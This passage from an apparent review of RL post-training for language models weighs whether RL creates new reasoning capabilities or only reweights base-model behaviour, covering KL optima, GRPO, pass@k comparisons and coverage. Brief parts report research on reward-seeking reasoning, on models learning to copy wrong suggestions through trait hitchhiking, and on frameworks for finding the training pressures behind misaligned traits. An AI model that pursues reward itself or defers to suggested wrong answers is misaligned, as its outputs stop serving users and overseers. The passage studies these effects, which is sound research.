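Answers that are more common in the demonstrations than in the base model's output have negative energy, so training favours them. If half the demonstrations show a behaviour that the base model shows 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 500 and the energy is −6.2β. Substituting the energy into the formula for the optimum cancels β and p₀, leaving p_demo. The two researchers point out that SFT doesn't calculate this energy. Minimising its usual loss amounts to minimising KL(p_demo ‖ q).

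SFT and RL can move a model toward the same distribution. If a developer fine-tunes a base model on its own accepted answers, the target is the base distribution restricted to accepted answers. RL with a pass-or-fail reward approaches the same distribution as the KL penalty coefficient β goes to zero.

But the same algebra works for any other target, including a stronger model's answers or gibberish. If the base model gives every answer some probability, we can find an energy that turns it into any model we like, so calling a change "reweighting" is not very informative unless something limits the factors. A reward between 0 and 1 does limit them, because no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(1/β). Demonstrations set no such limit, because the energy can take whatever value is needed to fit the data.

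SFT and RL also differ in how they move a model toward a target distribution. Korbak and colleagues note that the two methods minimise the KL divergence between model and target in opposite directions. SFT averages over the demonstrations, while KL-regularised RL averages over the model's own answers.

Suppose a model has one adjustable number, the log-odds of success, which gives a probability of success p. Increasing the log-odds slightly raises the SFT objective, ln p, at a rate of 1 − p, and raises the expected reward, p, at a rate of p(1 − p). When p is 0.1%, the SFT rate is 0.999 and the RL rate is about 0.001. When p is one in a billion, the SFT rate is still almost 1, but the RL rate is about one billionth. A demonstration therefore has its greatest effect when the model would almost never have produced the answer itself, while a reward has very little effect in that case.

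### What training on samples can find

The formula for q* assigns a probability to every possible answer, including answers that nobody has sampled. Suppose the base model succeeds once in a billion attempts and β is 0.04. The exponential factor is then about 72 billion, and the optimal success rate is 98.6%. In training, however, only about one in 125 million groups of eight rollouts (complete attempts) would contain a success.

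Many RLVR runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If one of eight answers succeeds, the average is 0.125. The success is 0.875 above it, each failure is 0.125 below, and training makes the success more likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the group provides no reward signal. A KL penalty still has an effect in such groups, but it only moves the model back towards its starting point.

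Longer training produces more responses, but a sufficiently rare behaviour is still unlikely to appear in any of them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, ran small experiments with 100 updates each, using 16 questions per update and eight responses per question, for a total of 12,800 responses per experiment. If training never made it more common, a behaviour with a probability of 0.1% would appear in about 13 of them. A behaviour with a probability of one in a billion would have about a one in 78,000 chance of appearing even once. *TrajEvolve* (2026) attributes slow early learning in complex environments to a similar shortage of successes, and supplies more by adding refined versions of the model's attempts to the training data.

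*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested how much the starting probability matters. The researchers used SFT to raise or lower the probability that a model would produce a particular target string, then trained each version with a sparse reward. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, produced the string 42.8% of the time after SFT raised its probability. The unmodified model and the version with lowered probability produced it 0.00% of the time, and neither learned it. On a reasoning task, a model first fine-tuned on the correct derivation reached about 85%, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%.

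The experiment is good evidence that the starting probability matters, because the researchers changed it deliberately. The paper's description of the missing behaviour as "outside of the base model's original distribution" goes further than the evidence, since a measured rate of 0.00% could reflect a probability of one in a million or one in a trillion. The conclusion also depends on which model is treated as the base. RL only made an available behaviour more reliable compared with the model that had already gone through SFT, but the two stages together probably created that behaviour compared with the original Qwen model.

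Theorists use coverage, roughly the probability that a base model gives to good answers, to explain when RL can work. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster and colleagues (2025) treat the model as a sampling oracle, which an algorithm can query for answers, and identify coverage as essential for computationally efficient learning. They note that the usual techniques have no explicit mechanism for seeking novelty, so they are unlikely to find, say, a new and correct proof by chance.

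Suppose an algorithm can only sample complete answers from a fixed model and check whether each one passes. If each sample passes with probability p, the first success takes 1/p samples on average. The failures before it give no indication of which answers would pass.

Coverage also affects how many draws it takes to sample from the ideal optimum, q*, without training. A developer can draw answers from the base model and accept each one with an appropriate probability. The average number of draws per accepted answer equals the largest factor by which q* raises any answer's probability. With a starting probability of 0.1% and a β of 0.1, this is 957 draws, which is practical. With a starting probability of one in a billion and a β of 0.04, it is about 986 million, which is not.

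Developers usually track pretraining by average next-token loss, which can be a poor predictor of later performance. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues show that next-token prediction also tends to improve coverage, and that coverage generalises faster than the loss does. Two pretrained models with similar losses could therefore be very different starting points for RL. The paper includes ways to use coverage when choosing between checkpoints.

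These arguments about rare successes consider one question at a time, but a network uses the same parameters for every question, so training on easy problems can change the success rate on hard ones that never produced a reward. In the previous section's 20-step example, raising the reliability of each step from 50% to 90% makes a complete solution about 127,000 times as likely. Because the model that generates the answers keeps changing during training, the base model's coverage doesn't determine what a long run can reach.

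*Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which a way of reasoning that starts out very improbable can still dominate after training if the RL tasks are diverse enough. The paper's concern is reasoning aimed at reward itself. The result depends on the toy model's assumptions and is a hypothesis about real systems, but it illustrates how rewards from many tasks could add up.

### Traits that rise along with the reward

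A reward raises the probability of whole answers, including features that the verifier ignores. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts, and one such feature appears in 60% of its successful answers but only 20% of its failures. Overall, 24% of its answers contain the feature. If reweighting raises the success rate to 90%, that share rises to 56%.

Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking and give an exact formula for it. Let s(y) measure the trait in an answer, and let ω(y) be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. For any trait that can be read off the text, the change in its average level is

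ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average level of a trait in a population. In a toy simulation where the researchers could list every possible answer, traits correlated with reward became more common, and traits that no answer displayed could not change at all.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts contained a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. With four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing. The covariance formula closely tracked the change during training.

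Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, with the aim of finding the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause. The researchers report that they verified the framework across RL pipelines. They want measurements that can test the mostly qualitative arguments in this area, such as Redwood Research's behavioural selection model. That model holds that, starting from some implicit prior, a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected.

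The Price equation applies to any update that doesn't raise a behaviour's probability from zero, including SFT on a stronger model's answers. It can show which behaviours training made more common, but not whether the model could already produce them within a given budget, which has to be measured separately.

### Does reweighting imply elicitation?

Li and Liu's claim that RL mostly reweights accessible behaviours relies on a strong KL penalty, but many RLVR runs have no KL penalty.

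A training run without an explicit penalty for moving away from the base model may still stay close to it. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The paper also notes that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm, already limits how far the model moves at each step. But PPO measures each step from the latest version of the model, not from the base model, so small steps add up. If the odds of a behaviour grow by 20% in each of 100 updates, they grow about 83-million-fold in total. Researchers therefore have to measure the distance from the base model instead of inferring it from the algorithm.

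A small KL divergence from the base model doesn't rule out creation. Raising a behaviour's probability from one in a million to one in ten requires a divergence of only about 1.1 nats, compared with 5.9 nats for raising it from 0.1% to 90%. The first figure is small because KL divergence is an average over the trained model's answers, and the probabilities of nine in ten of those answers hardly change. With a threshold of 0.1%, the first change counts as creation, while the second starts at the threshold and mainly improves reliability.

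Li and Liu also propose a mathematical boundary between elicitation and creation. They place it at the singularity in the SFT energy, whose magnitude grows without limit as the base probability of a demonstrated answer approaches zero. But softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so no answer reaches this boundary.

A very large finite energy can't serve as the boundary either. Even when the model always answers a question correctly, a particular response can have a probability of around 10^−2,000. If the demonstrations contain only that response, its energy is about −4,600β.

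The most serious difficulty is the conflict noted in the previous section. Reweighting can raise a behaviour's probability above the threshold for accessible support, in which case the mechanism suggests elicitation but the outcome suggests creation. The base probability needed for this depends on β. If the threshold is 0.1%, a β of 0.5 is enough only for behaviours with base probabilities above about one in 7,400, while a β of 0.1 is enough for any behaviour above about one in 22 million. In the table, a behaviour that starts at one in a million reaches 2.2% when β is 0.1.

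Conversely, if a model learns a new method from a teacher's demonstrations for problems that the base model already solves 5% of the time, a count of solved problems shows only that the model has become more reliable.

When the two criteria conflict, the outcome is the better basis for the label. Researchers can estimate the outcome by sampling both models under the same conditions. Li and Liu themselves say that the label depends on whether the behaviour was practically reachable before training. The mechanism still helps explain a gain and predict whether more training of the same kind would produce another.

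Training can reinforce a success only after the model has sampled one. This limits how often direct reweighting can create a capability, but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a run makes 800 attempts at each of 1,000 questions, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The chance of solving any particular question is only 0.08%, but the chance of at least one success in the run is about 55%. Training could then build on a solution that the base model would almost certainly have missed in 800 attempts at that question.

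## The case that reinforcement learning stays within the base model's reach

One way to test whether a training run created a capability is to give the base model many more attempts at the same problems. The best-known argument that RL creates few capabilities depends on this test:

1. If RL gave models new capabilities, trained models would solve problems that their base models fail even with many attempts.
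2. Trained models seldom solve such problems.
3. RL therefore mostly makes models more reliable at what they could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the argument prominent in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They also made the stronger claims that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths its RL-trained successor uses, and that training reduces the number of problems a model can solve.

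### Crossing curves

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters each with a version that other researchers had trained using GRPO. Those researchers trained the pretrained models without SFT and rewarded only correct final answers. The comparison also included Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong results on AIME 2024.

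For programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already been fine-tuned, because applying RL directly to a pretrained model tends to be unstable in those domains. One of them, a 14-billion-parameter model, was distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, with up to 16,384 tokens per response. They drew 128 responses per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the smallest ones, including AIME 2024.

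The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points, or roughly 24 problems, at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, RL gave an initial lead of nearly 30 points, but the base models still overtook Oat-Zero and DAPO. Code and visual reasoning followed the same pattern.

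Comparing the problems each model solved supports the claim that trained models rarely solve any that their starting models cannot. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, another starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

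### Would the base model have written the same reasoning?

Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, because a list of solved problems can't show whether the base model would have reasoned the same way. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 1.5 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of two thirds per token.

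Yue et al. (2025) chose two AIME 2024 problems at random and generated 16 responses to each with the base model and 16 with the RL-trained model. They then computed the base model's perplexity on both sets. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar to the lower part of the range for the base model's own, so they resembled the text the base model was most likely to write.

This is good evidence that RL didn't give the model an unfamiliar style of reasoning on those two problems. It is weaker evidence that the base model would have found the same solutions, because perplexity averages over all the tokens and can stay low even when a solution depends on a step the base model almost never takes. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one unusual idea, and the base model gives the token that introduces it a probability of one in a million. That token makes the whole response a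 million times less likely but raises its perplexity by only about 1.4%.

Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ProRL, an RL-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, and under its starting model. Lower perplexity means the text is more likely under the model. On AIME 2024 questions that only the starting model had solved, training raised the perplexity of Claude's reasoning from 1.70 to 2.12. On Olympiad questions that only ProRL had solved, training lowered it from 1.65 to 1.38. These changes are consistent with the losses and gains in solved questions, although the first version of ProRL gained only three Olympiad questions.

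### Algorithms, penalties and longer training

To test whether a poor choice of algorithm explained why the trained models fell behind, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems with six RL algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO). Each update used 128 problems, with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty.

On 821 test problems of the same kind, all six algorithms raised pass@1 from about 10% to between 24% and 28%. Pass@256 stayed between 67% and 70%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. The researchers treated the base model's pass@256 as a rough upper limit, and every trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below it. By this measure, RL had made only part of the base model's potential reliable.

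These results are less one-sided than the crossing curves. On MATH500, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model, and three of the six matched or slightly exceeded it on the 821 test problems. The deficit became clear only when the researchers continued the GRPO run:

| GRPO updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
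|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

Between updates 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems. By then the model had seen each training problem about 29 times, so some of the narrowing may come from repeating a small set of problems.

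The run also involved little exploration. Twenty-nine passes with eight responses each make about 230 attempts per problem, fewer than the 256 in the evaluation. If training hadn't changed the success rate, a problem that the base model solves once in 256 attempts would have been solved about once in the whole run. A run this small is a poor test of whether RL can find solutions that the base model would miss in 256 attempts.

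Increasing the number of responses per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k at large k, but the base model still scored higher, and that run lasted only 220 updates. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising because the optimum for such a small penalty would keep the base model's full variety of accepted answers. The drop probably comes from the path training took rather than from the optimum itself, though one setting is too little to establish that.

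RL also tends to make a model's output less random, which reduces the benefit of extra attempts. To check whether this explained the deficit, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, from 0.6 to 0.9 on one set of contest problems, until its token-level randomness matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so reduced randomness did not fully explain the deficit.

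### Lucky answers

Some of the correct answers on AIME may be lucky guesses. A program that picks at random from the thousand possible answers has a 64% chance of guessing the right one within 1,024 attempts. Over 30 problems, it would solve about 19 on average, the same number as the trained 7-billion-parameter model and four fewer than the base model.

Both models' wrong answers tend to cluster, but RL makes them cluster more tightly. Wu and colleagues drew 32 responses to each AIME 2024 problem and measured the entropy of the final answers. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average was 2.37 nats, equivalent to about 11 equally common answers per problem. For DAPO-32B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-32B with RL, it was 1.12 nats, or about three answers. When neither model can solve a problem, the one with more varied wrong answers is more likely to guess the right number by chance. Some of the base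 model's advantage at large k could therefore come from lucky guesses.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind rare successes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they checked, for each model, the 25 problems it solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of its problems, and the trained model for 23 of its own.

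Removing the AIME 2024 problems that the base model could occasionally get right without any reasoning left 18 of the 30. The curves for these 18 looked similar to the earlier ones. Among the hardest problems that the base model solved, its reasoning was valid for five of six, and a seventh was too ambiguous to classify. The trained model's reasoning was valid for four of six.

These checks make it unlikely that luck explains everything, but the AIME sample is tiny and the verdict depends on how strict the reader is. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct, for a problem about what a town's 900 residents own, contains two arithmetic errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. The model had found a valid formula, so this wasn't a blind guess, but a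 strict marker would reject the solution.

Programming tasks mostly avoid this problem, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. The base models' lead on code is therefore better evidence than their lead on AIME.

### Requiring correct reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K. It is calculated like pass@k, except that a response counts only if both its chain of thought (CoT) and its final answer are correct.

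An answer key covers only final answers, so the researchers used a separate 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning. The judge checked each chain of thought several times, and the researchers reported results under three rules: accept the chain if any check passes, if most pass, or only if all pass. They tested Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-32B, one of the pairs that Yue and colleagues had studied.

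The ordinary pass@k curves crossed as before, but under CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model couldn't have memorised its solutions.

The first version of the paper claimed in general terms that training improved results for all values of K. The published version (Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. On MATH500 and another contest set, the base model could solve the problems with enough attempts, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva is a poor match for DAPO's training data, since it has many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas DAPO trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. That may be right, but it also limits the result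 to problems close to the training set.

The judge could also underestimate the base model by rejecting sound but untidy reasoning more often than polished reasoning. The researchers checked by hand some cases where the base model had correct answers but the judge accepted none of its reasoning, and agreed with the rejections they examined. They acknowledge that relying on a language model as judge is a key limitation.

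In their theory, rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Sound reasoning then earns more reward on average, so GRPO makes it more common. Suppose that 1% of responses have sound reasoning and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 5% of responses with flawed reasoning. About 5.9% of all responses are then correct, and 15% of the correct ones have sound reasoning.

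Ideal reweighting preserves the proportions among correct responses, so the share with sound reasoning would stay at 15%. But this share rose when Wen and colleagues reproduced DAPO's training. By the end, on the training questions the model had mastered, the judge accepted the reasoning behind a median of about 70% of correct answers. Something besides ideal reweighting must have raised the share, perhaps reasoning habits that carried over between questions.

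Another experiment counts against the claim that the base model already contained every useful reasoning path. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on chains of thought from different stages of RL. Training on chains from later stages produced better results on AIME, and training on chains from the finished DAPO model nearly reproduced that model's performance. Chains sampled from the base model were less useful, even when they ended in correct answers.

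The evidence on code conflicts. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, an RL-trained model, clearly outperformed its starting model on most versions of the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark, with up to 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues tested the same pair with 2,048 attempts and found almost no difference. The starting model scored 62.8% and the trained model 62.5% on version 5, and they scored 64.1% and 63.4% on version 6. The starting model may have caught up with the extra attempts, or the two teams' prompts and settings may have differed. Running both protocols on the same samples would settle the question.

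### Counting gains and losses at larger budgets

Wu and colleagues drew many more responses per question than Yue and colleagues did. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 for most of their mathematics comparisons, 1,024 or 2,048 for other standard benchmarks, and up to 16,384 for one puzzle in the Reasoning Gym collection. The table gives the resulting counts, excluding the Reasoning Gym puzzles.

| RL-trained model | Starting model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
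|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
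| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | Phi4-Reason-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B, after RLVR | OLMo-2-1B, after DPO | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. Sampling noise alone would make gains and losses equally likely, so it can't explain 48 gains against 175 losses, but it could explain the smaller differences. With 39 changed questions, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as Phi4's 16 gains and 23 losses about a third of the time.

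The ratio of losses to gains also depends on how many questions each model had left to gain. Before RL, ProRL's starting model had solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, leaving 841. The second version of ProRL gained 5.7% of those 841 and lost 6.8% of the 2,563. The two rates are close, although the model lost 3.6 times as many questions as it gained. Some benchmarks left almost no room for improvement. On MATH500, the starting model had already solved 498 of 500 questions.

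The starting point is high because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on answers from its much stronger model R1. When ProRL solves only problems that this distilled model could already solve, RL has stayed within the distilled model's reach, which may be far beyond what the pretrained Qwen model could do. None of the starting models in the table came straight from pretraining.

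Wu and colleagues also tested DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been through distillation. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model had lower coverage than the base model on four of six benchmarks and higher coverage on two. On a set of 675 Olympiad problems, it solved 25 that the base model had missed, but failed on 61 that the base model had solved. Narrowing therefore isn't confined to distilled models. The gains are harder to dismiss here, though, because those 25 problems are 17% of the ones the base model had missed. Some of the gains are less secure because of the smaller number of attempts.

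The Reasoning Gym puzzles show that reliability can improve greatly without any gain in coverage. In hard graph colouring, a model must assign colours to points so that no two connected points match. ProRL's starting model solved 12% of these puzzles in one attempt, while ProRL solved 96%. The starting model reached 58% with 16 attempts and 94% with 512, and both models reached 100% by 2,048. Under the accessible-support definition, this is clearly elicitation at a budget of 2,048 attempts. On the puzzle with 16,384 attempts, however, ProRL was still ahead at the end, and its developers have made broader claims about problems that only the trained model can solve.

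On other puzzles, ProRL stopped benefiting from more attempts. In a task that involves counting animals' legs, it solved 28% in one attempt, 30% in two, and still 30% in 1,024, while its starting model rose from 4% to 40%. In a task about family relationships, ProRL went from 84% to 88% and its starting model from 14% to 100%. ProRL had become nearly deterministic in these tasks, so it solved a puzzle either in its first few attempts or not at all. But the answers are whole numbers or words from a short list, so many of the starting model's late successes could be guesses.

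### How coverage changes during training

To find out when losses occur, Wu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DAPO and tested it every 30 updates with 256 attempts per question. After 30 updates, the model had gained 13 Olympiad problems and lost 22. After 300 updates, it had gained 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%.

They also report that coverage on AIME 2025 and Minerva rose partway through training and then fell below its starting level. At its peak, coverage on each benchmark was only one question above where it started, which is well within sampling noise. The steady decline on the Olympiad problems is much better evidence.

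Wu and colleagues prove that ideal reweighting, which multiplies the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor, can't lower the success rate on that question or its pass@k for any k. Real training doesn't follow this ideal for at least two reasons.

Reinforcement learning favours solutions that are already common. Suppose the model has a separate score for each possible response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The average RL update to a response's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If a model uses algebra correctly in 9% of attempts, uses geometry correctly in 1%, and fails in the rest, and correct answers earn 1 and failures earn 0, the average reward is 0.1. The update for algebra is 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the update for geometry is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. Algebra becomes even more likely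 relative to geometry, although both methods earn the same reward.

A model uses the same parameters for every question, so learning to prefer algebra on common problems may also make it stop using geometry on a rare problem that needs it. This is a plausible explanation of the losses, but neither Yue and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested it directly.

The training recipe may matter too. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tested an RL variant called UARL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 256 attempts at each of 90 AIME problems. Pass@1 rose from 6.3% for the base model to 8.4% after training, and pass@256 rose from 43.3% to 44.4%. The pass@256 difference is only one problem, and guessing also affects these results, but the trained model didn't fall behind the base model.

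### Verifier errors and hidden gains

On AIME 2024, ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts per problem, and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%. A program guessing uniformly among the 1,000 possible answers would have about a 99% chance of solving all 30 problems with that many attempts. Pass@k on AIME is therefore nearly useless for comparing what the models can do when k is this large.

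False successes can also hide real gains. At the earlier error rate of one wrongly accepted response in 10,000, a base model with 8,192 attempts would appear to solve more than half of the problems it can't solve. If RL taught the model to solve these problems, they would be counted as preserved questions rather than gains. A larger budget shows more of what the base model can do, but it also produces more false successes, which make real creation harder to detect unless someone reads the accepted responses.

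A verifier that rejects correct answers can create apparent losses. The verifier in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* requires the normalised answer to match the key exactly and doesn't recognise mathematically equivalent forms. If the key says 0.5, a model that always writes 1/2 will fail however many attempts it has, while a model that varies its format will eventually pass. Wu and colleagues reduced this risk in the Reasoning Gym puzzles by cleaning up many formatting differences.

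Even a real loss of coverage doesn't show that the model gained nothing, because it can start solving some questions while it stops solving others. If only ten of ProRL's 48 gained questions are real gains, RL created ten capabilities at that budget and lost others. The net change helps in deciding whether the trade was worthwhile, or whether the trained model would make a good starting point for more RL, but whether RL can create capabilities depends only on the gains.

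The evidence therefore supports a limited claim about these open models, which have at most 32 billion parameters. RL mostly raised the success rate on problems the starting model could already solve, and it often made other solutions harder to find. Two perplexity tests and a few dozen hand-checked problems are not enough to establish the stronger claim that the base model contains every reasoning path the trained model uses. Testing that claim requires problems that the starting model almost never solves and that guessing is very unlikely to solve, along with training long enough to find new reasoning paths.

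## When reinforcement learning solves problems the base model does not

Ordinary benchmarks contain few problems that the starting model cannot solve and whose answers are hard to guess, so researchers often invent tasks that no pretraining data could contain. In the experiments below, the models had no teacher or tools during RL and learned only from their own samples and a reward.

### Longer training

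In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues claimed that prolonged RL expands what a model can reason about. As Wu and colleagues summarise the argument, base models catch up with RL-trained ones only in specialised domains that their earlier training covered well, and RL can add much more in other domains.

ProRL starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and uses GRPO with several changes that keep the model exploring during a long run. Dynamic sampling skips questions on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Decoupled clipping sets separate limits on how far an update can raise or lower a token's probability. A KL penalty holds the model near a reference model, but the developers periodically reset that reference to a recent version of the model being trained, so the penalty no longer holds it near the original.

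Resets greatly weaken the penalty over a whole run. If each stage between resets reached its optimum, it would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). After m stages the odds would have grown by a factor of e^(m/β), the same as in a single stage with a penalty of β/m. At β = 0.5, one stage would raise a success rate of 0.1% only to 0.7%, but four stages would raise it to 75%. Li and Liu's argument that a strong penalty keeps RL close to the base model therefore doesn't hold for a run with repeated resets.

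Wu and colleagues retested puzzles that ProRL's developers had highlighted as hard for the starting model. At the largest number of samples, ProRL was still ahead on three of them: a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, a puzzle called boxnet, and a version of graph colouring with 20 points. On most of the others, the starting model caught up with ProRL or overtook it.

The overall count excludes these puzzles. In that count, the second version of ProRL gained 48 questions and lost 175. These results do not show that RL adds more in less familiar domains. Although 39 of the 48 gains were outside mathematics, the starting model had also left far more non-mathematical questions unsolved. ProRL gained 5.5% of those, compared with 6.6% of the unsolved mathematical questions. Four of ProRL's authors, including Mingjie Liu, also co-wrote the paper that reported this count.

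ProRL is therefore evidence that RL can create a few capabilities, as measured over thousands of attempts, although training removed more questions from the set the model could solve than it added. ProRL doesn't explain why RL worked on those puzzles and not others, because nobody knows exactly what the starting model had already learned about them.

### Controlling what pretraining covered

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed that uncertainty by pretraining their own models. Each model had 100 million parameters and was pretrained on 10 billion tokens of word problems generated by a program. For each problem, the program builds a graph in which each quantity depends on others through simple arithmetic, then adds numbers and a story, such as animals in zoos or teachers in schools. The number of arithmetic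 operations sets the difficulty.

The graph also lets a second program check the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. The program accepts a solution only if the final answer is correct and every required quantity has the right value and depends on the right earlier quantities.

Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the base model solved nearly all problems of this length, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

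On problems with up to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, RL training on 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, and the largest gain in the experiment was 42 percentage points. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither pretraining nor that RL run had included. The reward stalled when the researchers trained only on problems within the pretraining range or only on problems with 17 to 20 operations.

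Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL raises pass@128 only if pretraining has not covered the task heavily and the RL problems are at the model's "edge of competence", difficult but not out of reach. They suggest choosing problems that the model fails in one attempt but solves in several. The first condition would explain why Yue and colleagues found no gains on standard mathematics benchmarks, which pretraining covers so well that there is little left to gain, while studies of unfamiliar puzzles did find some.

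RL can also fail when pretraining includes too little of a setting. In another experiment, pretraining included problems of every length in one story setting but only two-operation problems in a second. RL then used both settings equally, with problems of up to 20 operations. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the models failed to transfer their skill to it, but at 1% they learned to solve even its longest problems.

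Mid-training, a stage of ordinary next-token training on problems at the edge of a model's competence, can prepare the model for RL. In one comparison with equal compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. But with larger compute budgets, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on those problems.

These results are unusually clean, but 128 attempts is a small number. If the base model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, it will still fail all 128 about half the time. The researchers chose problems with 11 to 14 operations because the base model could sometimes solve them, so the gains there are partly elicitation. The case for creation depends on the problems with 15 to 20 operations.

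Even there, the model may not have learned a new way to combine steps. Suppose it gets each step right 70% of the time. Its pass@128 would be 97% on problems with 10 steps and only 10% on problems with 20. Raising the reliability of each step to 85% would lift pass@128 on the 20-step problems to 99%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* raises this possibility in its title, and an increase in pass@128 can't rule it out.

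### Tasks with no initial successes

If a model never solves a task, GRPO has no successes to reinforce. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a way around this for one set of puzzles. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model writes each factory as a program in a small language they invented, and the prompt explains the rules. In a family of puzzles called HAS, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

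The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, failed all 12,800 attempts at these puzzles, 128 for each of the 100 test puzzles. At 95% confidence, its average success rate was below about one in 4,300, and at most 23 of the puzzles could have had a success rate above 0.1%.

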